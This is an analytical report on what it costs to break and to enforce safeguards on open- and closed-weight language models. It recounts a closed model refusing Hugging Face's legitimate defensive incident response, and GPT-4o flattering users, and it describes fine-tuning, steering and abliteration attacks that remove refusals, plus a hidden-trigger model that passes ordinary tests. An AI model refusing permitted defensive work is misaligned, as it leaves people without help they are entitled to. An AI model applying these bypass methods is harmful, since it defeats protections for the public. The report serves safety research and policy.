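# The costs of breaking and enforcing AI model safeguards, with open and closed weights

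## Safeguards, access to weights, and how the costs are counted

A large language model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, together with a fairly small program that runs them. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and change it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Models released this way are called open-weight models, and they include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers, or with a licensed host, and sell access to a closed model as a service, as Anthropic does with Claude and Google does with Gemini.

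Both open-weight and closed-weight models have absorbed information that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers try to stop the models from passing it on, and any measure with that purpose is a safeguard. Attackers have found ways around the safeguards of both kinds of model, so the practical questions are how much money and skilled time a break takes, how much the defender spends to raise that amount, and how both amounts change once the weights are public.

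Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but nobody can withdraw published weights. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because the risks cross borders and nobody can recall a released model.

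### The layers of protection

The innermost layer is refusal training. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on examples of good answers, including refusals of harmful requests. The tendency to refuse is then stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer a harmful request anyway. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so whoever finds one can reuse it.

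The developer can place classifiers around the model. These are separate, usually smaller models that check the request, the answer or the main model's internal activity and block what looks harmful. A jailbreak that stops the main model from refusing may still fail because the classifier evaluates the text independently.

The provider's control of the service backs up both. The provider can log requests, ask customers who they are, limit how fast an account sends queries, and ban it. Once it learns of a jailbreak, it can also retrain a classifier or the model and move every user to the new version at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered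 users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

| Layer | Where it sits | On a closed service | After a download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Part of the model every user reaches | Arrives with the file; the holder can try to train or edit it away |
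| Classifiers | In separate programs around the model | The provider decides when they run | The holder decides, and can leave them out |
| Monitoring and account bans | In the provider's records | The provider sees requests and can suspend users | Absent |
| Patches and recalls | In the provider's control of the running copy | One update reaches everybody | Updates are voluntary; old copies go on working |

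The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) similarly divides safeguards into those built into the model, those that form a scaffold around it, and procedures such as audits and customer checks. It says that a user who has the weights can trivially disable the scaffold. A filter in the scaffold is a separate program, so the person running the model can leave it off. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) adds that local use also lacks a cloud provider's usage logs and enforced terms of service.

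Filters shipped with open weights still have some value. The UK AI Security Institute thinks they help against accidents and unsophisticated users, and they save work for companies that build products on the model and want it to behave well. Many people also use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can run classifiers and ban accounts like any other provider. None of this stops someone who has the weights from removing the filter.

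After release, only safeguards inside the weights still apply. These include both safety training and the removal of hazardous material from the training data, since gaps in a model's knowledge remain in the weights just as learned refusals do. Tse and colleagues call safety training the only mitigation that still applies, which is strictly too narrow because their framework also ranks data removal among the most durable defences. Their claim does hold for refusals. However, a holder of the weights can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on a small dataset), and Casper and colleagues hold that enough data and training will undo any model's safeguards. On their account, tamper resistance (how much modification a safeguard survives) can at most make this work onerous.

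### Three levels of access

An attacker using chat or an API (the programming interface through which software sends requests) controls only the input text. Every attempt passes through the provider's classifiers and may appear in its logs.

Paid fine-tuning lets a customer customise a closed model without receiving its weights. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private copy of the model on them and gives the customer access to that copy. Most customers want a house style or a specialised skill, but fine-tuning can also weaken the model's refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections this way, and comments that the removal is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public. With a closed model, the provider can still inspect the uploaded data, screen the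 customised model's answers and close the account. Inspection can miss harmful training data that an attacker has disguised, and Casper and colleagues list reliably detecting such data as an unsolved problem.

OpenAI is narrowing this middle level of access. According to its *Deprecations*, it closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on July 2 to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, no existing customer will be able to start a new fine-tuning job. OpenAI lists the change among ordinary product retirements and gives no safety reason for it. Google still documents fine-tuning for its closed models in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*.

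An attacker with the full weights can do anything a developer could do with the finished model, including fine-tuning it unobserved, altering its internal signals as it runs (activation steering), and leaving off every external filter. The remaining obstacles are hardware and know-how, which are substantial for the largest models. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on off-the-shelf tools; skilled developers with a single machine; professional teams capable of full fine-tuning; and well-resourced actors comparable to a model developer. They expect the risk from frontier open-weight models to concentrate among the well-resourced, because serving and retraining such models takes a lot of computing power. But they also note that a capable team can strip the safeguards once and publish the altered copy, which ordinary users then only need to download.

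Developers can also choose levels of access between closed and open weights. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners controlled access to its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Closed weights can also be stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that thieves could strip the safeguards from the most capable models without facing the legal or commercial pressure that restrains a company, though there was no confirmed public case as of December 2025. The cost of defeating a closed model's safeguards therefore can never be higher than the cost of stealing its weights and then defeating whatever protection is left in them.

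### Cost to break

The idea of measuring security by the attacker's cost is older than language models. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) argued that software developers had little reason to invest in security because buyers were willing to pay for it but could not tell a secure product from an insecure one. He proposed comparing products by their cost to break, "the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability". He took the notion from cryptography, where people had long judged a cipher by how much an adversary would have to spend to break it with the cheapest tools and the best known methods.

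He also proposed measuring it by offering rewards. If a tester sells you a working attack on a product for $5,000 (an invented figure), the product's cost to break is at most $5,000, since a criminal could have bought the attack at the same price. To find a lower bound, the developer offers a fixed reward for every new vulnerability and repairs each one as it comes in. Once the reports stop, the developer can say that breaking the product costs at least the reward, because anyone able to do it for less would have claimed the reward.

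Both halves of the method work for a closed AI model, but for a released open-weight model the lower bound holds only until the first successful break. The developer can pay for the report but cannot repair the copies already released, so from then on a break costs only what it takes to obtain the one already found. Money spent on finding weaknesses in an open-weight model is therefore most useful before release. Pricing a break of AI safeguards also requires deciding what counts as one, since a single lucky answer is worth much less than a method that works every time. Attempts to estimate the price therefore look for a dependable method. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), for instance, estimates in dollars what a budget-conscious attacker would spend to find a reusable universal jailbreak.

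Schechter illustrated the measure with a rule of thumb that a system nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money. He added in a footnote that the rule assumes the thief can't spread the cost of the attack over ten or more thefts. At ten thefts, the attack costs $100 per theft, which leaves no margin of safety. In economic terms, most of the difference between open and closed weights is in whether an attacker can spread the cost this way.

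### Weakest links and highest walls

The arrangement of a system's defences determines how the costs of breaking them combine. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2002), distinguishes three arrangements. Under total effort, the reliability of a system with two defenders depends on the sum of their efforts, x₁ + x₂, as when builders thicken a single city wall. Under weakest link, it depends on the smaller effort, min(x₁, x₂), as when the enemy will come over the wall at its lowest point. Under best shot, it depends on the larger effort, max(x₁, x₂), as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

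When a closed model has layered safeguards, a harmful request has to get past the refusal training and then a classifier, and the answer may have to get past another classifier. Breaking through is at least as hard as beating the strongest layer, and if anything harder, because one input has to beat all the layers at the same time. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifiers, which leaves only the refusal training. How much protection is lost depends on which layer was strongest, and if the developer relied mainly on classifiers, nearly all of it is lost.

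An attacker, though, needs only one route to work, which makes defense a weakest-link problem. There are many ways to phrase a request and many products built on one model, and several models may be good enough for the purpose. Varian shows that weakest-link systems become less reliable as the number of defenders rises, because reliability depends on the defender for whom effort is most costly. If we apply that to AI developers, one capable and poorly protected model sets the cost for everyone whose harmful purpose it can serve, and if its weights are open, the developer cannot raise that cost later.

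*The Weakest Link Fallacy* rejects weakest-link reasoning, arguing that properly designed secure systems are over-engineered to survive the failure of one part, as an aeroplane keeps flying when an engine fails. This is a fair description of stacked classifiers, but it has little relevance to model weights that someone has already downloaded. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) makes an economic objection. It points out that most internet users take poor precautions and come to no visible harm, which would be odd if attackers always found the weakest link. Its explanation is that an attacker working on a mass scale has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of somebody's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than they are worth.

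The argument is weaker for a universal jailbreak or a copy of a model with its safeguards removed, because the attacker does the hard part once and later users don't have to repeat it.

### Fixed cost, marginal cost and attacks that scale

Breaking a safeguard has a fixed cost K for finding the break and a marginal cost m for each use of it. K is the same whether the break is used once or a thousand times. The marginal cost covers what each use requires, such as query fees or rented hardware. N uses therefore cost K + mN in total, or K/N + m per use.

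Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research built his account of internet crime on this difference. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), he separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on how many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which need work on every victim. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014), he writes the condition for a scalable attack as C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N), where C(N) is the cost of attacking N users, so doubling the number of users attacked adds very little to the cost. Mass email is the standard example. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on Herley's 2010 talk, explained that once the equipment is in place, sending ten million fraudulent messages costs hardly more than sending five million. An attack satisfies Herley's condition when K is large and m is small. A universal jailbreak and a stripped copy of an open-weight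 model both satisfy it, but a jailbreak that someone has to rework by hand for each question does not.

Herley adds that scale has a price of its own. An attack that reaches millions is hard to miss; it alerts defenders and attracts competitors. For a closed model this is a serious constraint, since every use of a shared jailbreak gives the provider another chance to notice. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, had already worked out what such chances are worth. They consider a thief who has found an unreported flaw in a widely installed system and uses it on one victim after another until someone discovers the flaw and the manufacturer patches it. The expected value of the flaw to the thief is

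E = [(1 − P_f) · ℓ − P_c · F] / P_d

where ℓ is the loot from a successful theft, P_f the chance that an attempt fails, P_c the chance of capture and conviction, F the punishment expressed in money, and P_d the chance that a given use exposes the flaw and leads to a patch. The numerator is the expected profit from one theft. Dividing by P_d accounts for repetition. After each theft the flaw is still usable with probability 1 − P_d, so the expected number of thefts is 1 + (1 − P_d) + (1 − P_d)² + …, and that sum equals 1/P_d. A defender who doubles the chance of detection halves the thief's expected takings, even if no thief ever goes to prison and no single attack fails.

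Finding the flaw is worthwhile only if E exceeds K. Monitoring and quick patching therefore make it less worthwhile to look for flaws in a closed model, even though they come too late to prevent the first misuse. For a downloaded model, P_d is practically zero because the developer can't alter a copy on somebody else's disk, whatever it finds out. The sum then has no limit in the formula, and in practice it is limited only by how many people want the model and how long it takes for a better one to replace it.

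### What the defender pays

Research is the defender's fixed cost. It includes designing the safeguards, training the classifiers, and paying red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. This cost recurs because new models and new attacks make earlier work outdated.

Computation is a marginal cost that a closed provider pays on every query, and almost all queries are harmless. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes a small example, in which the model reads its own finished answer and gives a one-word verdict. This takes one extra pass per request and much less computation than writing the answer. The defence also processes the incoming text, which adds no measurable overhead. Testing was slower, and eight full runs of attacks that adapt to the defence took about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card. The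 check on answers helped more than a second filter on requests, but a check of this kind only catches harm that the model can recognise in its own output.

The cost of safeguards that is hardest to see in a budget falls on people who are wrongly refused. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) recounts that after an OpenAI agent breached Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open-weight AI, the company wanted to use Anthropic's Opus model to investigate and respond. Opus refused because its cybersecurity safeguards did not distinguish this defensive work from an attack, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead. Even if a filter wrongly blocks only one legitimate request in a thousand, a service with ten million legitimate requests a day turns away ten thousand of them (the rate and volume are illustrative). A stricter filter raises attackers' costs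 but also blocks more legitimate requests.

A developer of open weights pays nothing per query for copies that other people run, and users can train away mistaken refusals themselves. But the developer has to do nearly all its safety spending before release, and it cannot correct the safeguards afterward.

Whether spending on defence is worthwhile also depends on the attacker. Varian describes a contest in which the defender pays c per unit of effort and gains v if the system holds, while the attacker pays d per unit and gains w if it fails. When c/v is smaller than d/w, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter an attack. When c/v is larger, the defender must make its maximum effort and the attacker keeps trying. A budget for defending against AI misuse therefore needs estimates of v and w, which are much harder to obtain than estimates of the costs.

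### A shared break, with invented numbers

Suppose finding a reliable way past a model's safeguards costs $10,000, whether the weights are open or closed, and each use afterwards is free. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose it costs $10,000 to find a way to break a model's safeguards. If the weights are public, the finder can share the break with 1,000 other holders, which brings the cost down to $10 each, and the break keeps working. If 10,000 people shared it, the cost would be $1 each. On a closed service, the provider notices and patches the break after 20 people have used it, so the cost is $500 each, and the next person has to spend another $10,000 to find a new one.

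| | Public weights | Closed service |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one break | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| People served before it stops working | 1,000, with no upper limit | 20 |
| Cost per person | $10 | $500 |
| Cost of serving 1,000 people | $10,000 | $500,000, for 50 successive breaks |

The initial break is equally hard in both columns, so the fifty-fold gap comes entirely from reuse. In Schechter and Smith's terms, being patched after an average of 20 uses corresponds to a P_d of 5%. A provider that raised P_d to 10% would cut the number of users to 10 and raise the price to $1,000 each. A slower provider that let 100 people use the break would lower the price to $100 each. A lone attacker who needs a single answer and shares nothing pays $10,000 in either column, because patching only protects against people who would reuse the break later.

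Sharing is also less attractive for someone with a jailbreak for a closed service than for someone with open weights. Publishing the jailbreak makes it stop working sooner, so a person who values it has a reason to keep it secret, and the 20 uses may all be his own. A holder of open weights loses nothing by sharing a copy with the safeguards removed.

Assuming equal fixed costs favors open weights. Casper and colleagues note that even where a model withstands thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, carrying them out may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Assuming free use favors the closed service. If each holder of a very large open model had to rent $300 worth of hardware to run it, the cost per person would be $310, compared with $500 plus some query fees for the closed service, and the gap would be much smaller. The example also assumes that every new break of the closed service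 costs as much as the last. Patches may remove the easiest vulnerabilities and make the next break more expensive, or attackers may learn from each success and make it cheaper.

These cost figures don't account for skill. The $10 share is of no use to someone who can't run the model, and the $10,000 may represent weeks of work by a person few attackers could hire. Tse and colleagues describe four groups, of which the weaker ones depend on the stronger to do the work and share the result for free.

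The risk of being caught, the term P_c · F in the formula, also depends on whether the weights are open or closed. A user of a closed service has an account, usually a means of payment, and a record of requests that the provider can hand to the police. Someone running a downloaded model at home creates no such record with the developer, so his expected punishment for using the model is smaller. The risk from anything he does afterwards is the same in both cases.

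The example also leaves out the value of what the attacker obtains. Herley stresses that gaining access is not the same as profiting from it, and cites a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 but apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. A model that has stopped refusing may offer little that a library does not. Its uplift, meaning how much further it moves someone towards a harmful goal than other sources would, is then small, and breaking it is not worth even $10. Closed models are more capable on average, so breaking one may still be the better purchase at fifty times the cost of breaking an open one. Comparing cost with gain hardly applies to some attackers. Schechter and Smith restrict their analysis to thieves, who will not mount an attack they expect to lose money on, and expressly distinguish them from terrorists. If an attacker does not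 mind losing money, a high cost to break protects the model only if he cannot raise that much.

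## Removing refusals by retraining or editing a model

### The 2023 experiments

In the summer of 2023, Meta published the weights of Llama 2, so outsiders could retrain it, and OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the closed model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether the two models would still refuse harmful requests after retraining.

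The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the seven-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 on 10, 50 or 100 examples, each pairing a harmful request with a compliant answer. They then tested the models on 330 other harmful requests they had written, 30 for each of 11 categories based on Meta's and OpenAI's lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

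| Harmfulness rate | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat (open weights) | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The training fee for the ten-example run on GPT-3.5 was less than $0.20, which doesn't include the time the researchers spent working out what to do. The test requests were new to the models, so the training had weakened refusal in general rather than only teaching them ten answers.

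OpenAI's screening of uploaded data did not stop any of this. A second set of ten examples, none overtly harmful, raised the rates to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 and 72.1% for Llama. Customers could also raise the rates unintentionally. Training on popular, harmless datasets of the sort a company might use to customise a chatbot raised GPT-3.5's rate from about 5% to 31.8% with one dataset and 23.9% with another. Llama's rose from almost nothing to between 12.1% and 18.8%.

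Keeping GPT-3.5's weights private did not protect it, because OpenAI sold access to training. The price of removing refusals depended on that access, regardless of whether the weights were open or closed. Training on ten examples weakened the closed model's refusals more than the open model's, but two models that differ in size and training are too few to show that closed models are easier to retrain.

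FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, reached the same conclusion with newer models in *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025). It retrained an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and three closed models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Before retraining, the models refused nearly everything and scored at most 6% for harmfulness. Afterwards, all four scored above 80%. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that paid fine-tuning services were still vulnerable later in 2025, and *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) found the same in April 2026.

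A provider that sells fine-tuning keeps some control. It runs the training itself, so it can mix safety examples into whatever the customer uploads. When Qi and colleagues added 100 such examples to the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate was 23.0% instead of 91.8%, which is still more than ten times the rate before fine-tuning. *Illusory Safety* concludes that a simple filter on the customised models' answers would have defeated the attacks it describes on the closed models. More sophisticated attacks might get past such a filter. Testing the customised model before handing it over is less dependable. Qi and colleagues built one that gave harmful answers to only 4.2% of requests in an ordinary test but to 63.3% under conditions known only to its maker.

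OpenAI's withdrawal from self-serve fine-tuning will slowly close this route for its models. In a May 2026 update to *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), OpenAI promised that customised models will keep working until it retires their base models.

### Why removal is cheap

A model gains nearly all of its knowledge before refusal training starts. Refusal training uses far less data than that earlier stage and mainly changes which requests the model will answer, so someone who wants to undo it doesn't have to teach the model any chemistry or programming. Qi and colleagues inferred from their ten-example result that current safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model".

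If they are right, a stripped model should know as much as the original and differ mostly in its willingness to answer. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested this at FAR.AI on two open-weight families, Llama 3 (1 to 405 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion). They measured knowledge with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. They measured willingness with 1,111 openly dangerous requests.

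The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, and the stripped ones with up to 95%. Scores on the knowledge questions hardly moved. Dombrowski and colleagues combine the two measurements by multiplication:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on the knowledge questions × share of dangerous requests answered

The safety gap is the difference between the stripped model and the original in this number, the share of questions answered correctly multiplied by the share of dangerous requests answered. The gap widens as models grow. The smallest Llama got about 55% of the biology questions right and the largest about 85%. If, for simplicity, both answer 5% of dangerous requests before stripping and 95% after, the small model goes from 0.03 to 0.52 and the large one from 0.04 to 0.81. Anyone who tested only the originals would think the two models were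 about equally safe. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, published information suggests that leading open-weight developers were testing only the originals.

The measure is crude, as its inventors admit. A model that knew nothing but never refused would still score 0.25, because guessing among four options gets a quarter of the questions right. Picking the right option is also very different from guiding someone through months of laboratory work. But the main finding, that knowledge scores stayed about the same while compliance rose sharply, doesn't depend on multiplying the two.

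Retraining the models to remove refusals lowered their scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. A second method, which edits the weights directly without training, left the scores almost as high as before.

### Steering and direct edits

Activation steering and direct edits both rely on the finding that a model's internal activity shows recognisable patterns when it is about to refuse. Someone who holds the weights can suppress those patterns. Steering suppresses them while the model runs and leaves the weights file unchanged. A direct edit, which hobbyists call abliteration, changes the file permanently, and anyone can then copy the edited version.

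Retraining or editing a model often fails to remove its refusals. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) applied one standard edit to 24 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to a trillion weights. The three work for Cracken AI, a security company that wanted a model willing to help with authorised break-ins, so they tried to remove refusals about hacking and keep the rest. Refusals of cybercrime requests fell by an average of only 15.5 percentage points across the models.

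Model size was a poor predictor of how much refusals would fall, and the method of safety training was a better one. Overall refusals fell by 38.9 points in a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 8 billion weights, by 1.4 points in the version with 14 billion, and not at all in Mistral Large, which has 123 billion.

Their best result was on Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Refusals of cybersecurity requests dropped from 100% to 7% on the team's own test, but only from 88% to 51% on a collection of published requests. The edited models complied most readily with requests similar to those used to prepare the edit. Refusal also seems to involve more of the network in very large models, so the narrow edits used in earlier research are not enough for them.

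The failures do not show that the models are secure, because Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge that other tools can remove refusals from models that withstood their edit. Those tools remove refusals on every subject, but most attackers would not mind that. The reported successes may also be overstated, because the researchers counted refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases. A model that stopped apologising but wrote something useless would count as compliant.

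Adam Hadley, who directs the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, wrote in the journal CTC Sentinel (2026) that removing refusals from the largest models is uncertain and in many cases makes them worse. Hadetskyi and colleagues found only slight damage. On a broad exam of general knowledge, the largest loss was 2.8 percentage points, in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. No other model's score moved by more than 0.6 points, including that of Kimi K2, which is bigger, so size alone does not explain DeepSeek-V3's loss.

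Exams can miss changes in judgement, however. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested for such changes by having models predict each week whether 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall, a task that gave them nothing to refuse. Across 21,600 predictions, edited versions of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 predicted a rise 12.2 and 7.4 percentage points more often, respectively, than the originals did from the same evidence. The edited Gemma reported slightly less confidence than the original, and the edited Qwen considerably more. None of the original or edited models outperformed holding the shares.

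These were mid-sized models, with 26 and 30 billion weights, so the result may not hold for models with a trillion. Still, it means that anyone who lets a stripped model make decisions is relying on judgement that nobody has tested. Stripped files from strangers can also have more mundane faults. One file Fafuła downloaded came with an outdated template that garbled the model's input and ruined a whole run of the experiment.

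### What a removal costs

An attacker could avoid refusals altogether by taking a raw model, one that has only learned to predict text, and teaching it to follow instructions without any safety training. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a defence against hostile retraining, compares this approach with removing a model's existing refusals. Removing refusals from models of 3 to 8 billion weights took between 1.00 and 1.83 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Three published projects that carried out instruction tuning from scratch, on models of 7 to 13 billion weights, took 500, 1,024 and 2,560 GPU-hours. The paper estimates that starting from a raw model takes about 270 to 1,400 times as many GPU-hours as removing refusals.

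Both ends of that range come from dividing by 1.83, the figure for their most compute-intensive attack, so their other attacks would give higher ratios. But they used newer chips than the instruction-tuning projects did, and a newer chip does more work per hour. The largest of the three projects also used a bigger model than any they attacked. The comparison therefore supports only a rough figure of "hundreds of times".

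At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, stripping refusals from one of these models would cost $3 to $5.50, and instruction tuning from scratch would cost $1,500 to $7,680. A small group could afford either, but instruction tuning also requires a good dataset and the skill to use it. Stripping is attractive because the developer has already paid to turn the raw model into a capable assistant.

The other published costs cover different things and are only roughly comparable.

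| Work | Models | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service | Under $0.20 |
| *Jailbreak-Tuning*, 2025 | Closed models, through paid services | $50 and 1.5 to 4 hours per job on average |
| *Jailbreak-Tuning*, 2025 | Open-weight models of about 8 billion weights | About 15 minutes per job on H100 chips |
| Yoon and colleagues, 2026 | Four closed OpenAI models | About $0.10 to $1.70 each |
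| Feng and colleagues, 2026 | Open-weight models, 3 to 8 billion weights | 1.00 to 1.83 GPU-hours each |
| Hadetskyi and colleagues, 2026 | 24 open-weight models, up to a trillion weights | About 600 GPU-hours for all edits and tests |

The last row comes to 25 GPU-hours per model, including testing. For the biggest models, the obstacle is getting enough memory in one machine. Hadetskyi and colleagues used a machine with eight high-end H200 chips. Dombrowski and colleagues, using eight older H100s, could not remove refusals from the 405-billion-weight Llama with their own toolkit. They had to write separate code to retrain a compressed version, and could not apply the direct edit to it. The problem nearly disappears at the next size down. CTC Sentinel cites a 2023 experiment in which retraining a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on a single graphics card, for less than $200, reduced its refusal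 rate to roughly 1%.

These sums are too small to deter anyone with a serious purpose. The hardware and skill needed to modify the largest models might, but if the weights are open, one person who has both can modify the model and share it with others.

### After the first removal

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 repackaged copies on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, or 2.4 copies for each original. Repackaging usually means compressing a model so that it runs on an ordinary computer. Different people usually do the stripping and the repackaging, and only 24% of those who strip models also repackage them.

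Taking down an original achieves little, because the copies are in other accounts and on other sites. Three accounts had produced 52% of the repackaged copies. One of them, the source of 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its files, but people who had downloaded those files still have them.

Stripping refusals from a model has also become easier. Until late 2025 it required some knowledge of how a model works inside. Then a free tool automated it, and the number of new stripped models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. 10a Labs counts entries on the site, and several entries can contain the same weights, so the number of distinct models is smaller.

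New applications built on stripped models began to multiply on the code-sharing site GitHub in mid-2025, before the tool existed, as ready-to-run versions became simpler to install, so a larger supply of models was not the main driver of use. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. Many of the models in circulation are small, and 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion weights. Models of this size suit laptops and home graphics cards but are much smaller than the most capable open-weight models.

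In an earlier count, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The site had flagged only 16.5% of them as breaking its content policy. The average for models with their refusals removed is probably lower, because the most downloaded entry, with 20 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, Mistral's own unmodified release. Downloads also outnumber users, because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly.

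Even so, the average can be used to estimate how much sharing lowers the cost per person. If a removal costs $200 and 15,461 people download the result, the removal costs 1.3 cents per person, not counting the cost of running the model. With a tenth as many downloads, it would be 13 cents.

### Stripped and unmodified models compared

Tech Against Terrorism tested how such downloaded models respond to requests for help with terrorism. For the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which Hadley reported in CTC Sentinel in July 2026, it graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The pilot covered 26 of the 152 ways of misusing AI for terrorism that the organisation has listed. Each test was a single written request, with no follow-up or jailbreak attempt.

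Two of the 27 models were versions that third parties had stripped of their refusals and put on mainstream download sites. One complied with 89% of the requests and the other with 100%. Across the whole pilot, models refused outright in 57% of cases, and in another 15% they warned that the request was dangerous but still answered it. About a third of all responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would find.

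Among the unmodified models, safety rankings did not split mainly by whether the weights were open or closed. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with a model from the Chinese company MiniMax close behind. Four closed models are a small sample, and with about 90 responses per model, differences between neighbouring ranks may mean little. Still, Falcon3's rank shows that a developer can publish a model's weights and also train it to refuse well.

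The ranking describes models as their developers supplied them, when someone asks once and accepts the answer, so it does not measure how hard they are to break. Falcon3's place depends on refusals that anyone with the model file can try to remove, while someone trying to remove Claude's would first need access to its training. The 89% and 100% figures measure only willingness to answer, and a small model stripped of its refusals may agree to everything but get much of it wrong.

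Hadley expects the future of AI to depend on open weights and does not oppose them. Hadley asks developers to try removing refusals from their own models before release, to publish the results, and to consider a controlled release or no release if a highly capable model's refusals can be removed. Hadley knew of no major open-weight release for which the developer had published such a test, although OpenAI had reported one for gpt-oss in 2025.

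## Training open weights to resist tampering

Removing the refusals from a small open-weight model costs a few dollars. Tamper-resistant training tries to raise that cost by changing the weights before release so that retraining takes much longer or ruins the model.

### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They assume an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune them on a limited budget, for example 500 steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly using a batch of examples. They exclude jailbreaks and attackers who could pay a large part of the original training cost, since those attackers could train a model without safeguards.

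They used TAR mainly to suppress hazardous knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, and made separate versions for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They first pushed the model's internal response to text on the hazardous subject towards random noise. With this step alone, accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions dropped to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but fine-tuning attacks brought it back to 61.6%.

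The tamper-resistance training comes next. It repeats the following cycle 750 times:

1. Run a simulated attack on the current weights, fine-tuning them for 64 steps.
2. Measure, at several points during the attack, how well the attacked version still withholds the hazardous knowledge.
3. Go back to the weights as they were before the attack, and adjust them in the direction that would have made the attacked versions safer.
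4. In the same adjustment, penalise any loss of ability on harmless text.

In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[L_safety(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_ability(θ)

where attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, E is the average over the simulated attacks, L_safety is high when the attacked model has recovered the hazardous knowledge, and L_ability is high when the model has become worse at everything else. The two λs set how much each goal counts. Ordinary safety training would put θ itself inside the first term, and so would reward a model for being safe only until somebody changes it.

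The choice of L_safety mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded high training error for the attacker, they got a model on which the error jumped in the first few steps and then fell. They got better results by rewarding the attacked model for being as uncertain as possible about the next word of a hazardous text, which kept the error high throughout the simulated attack.

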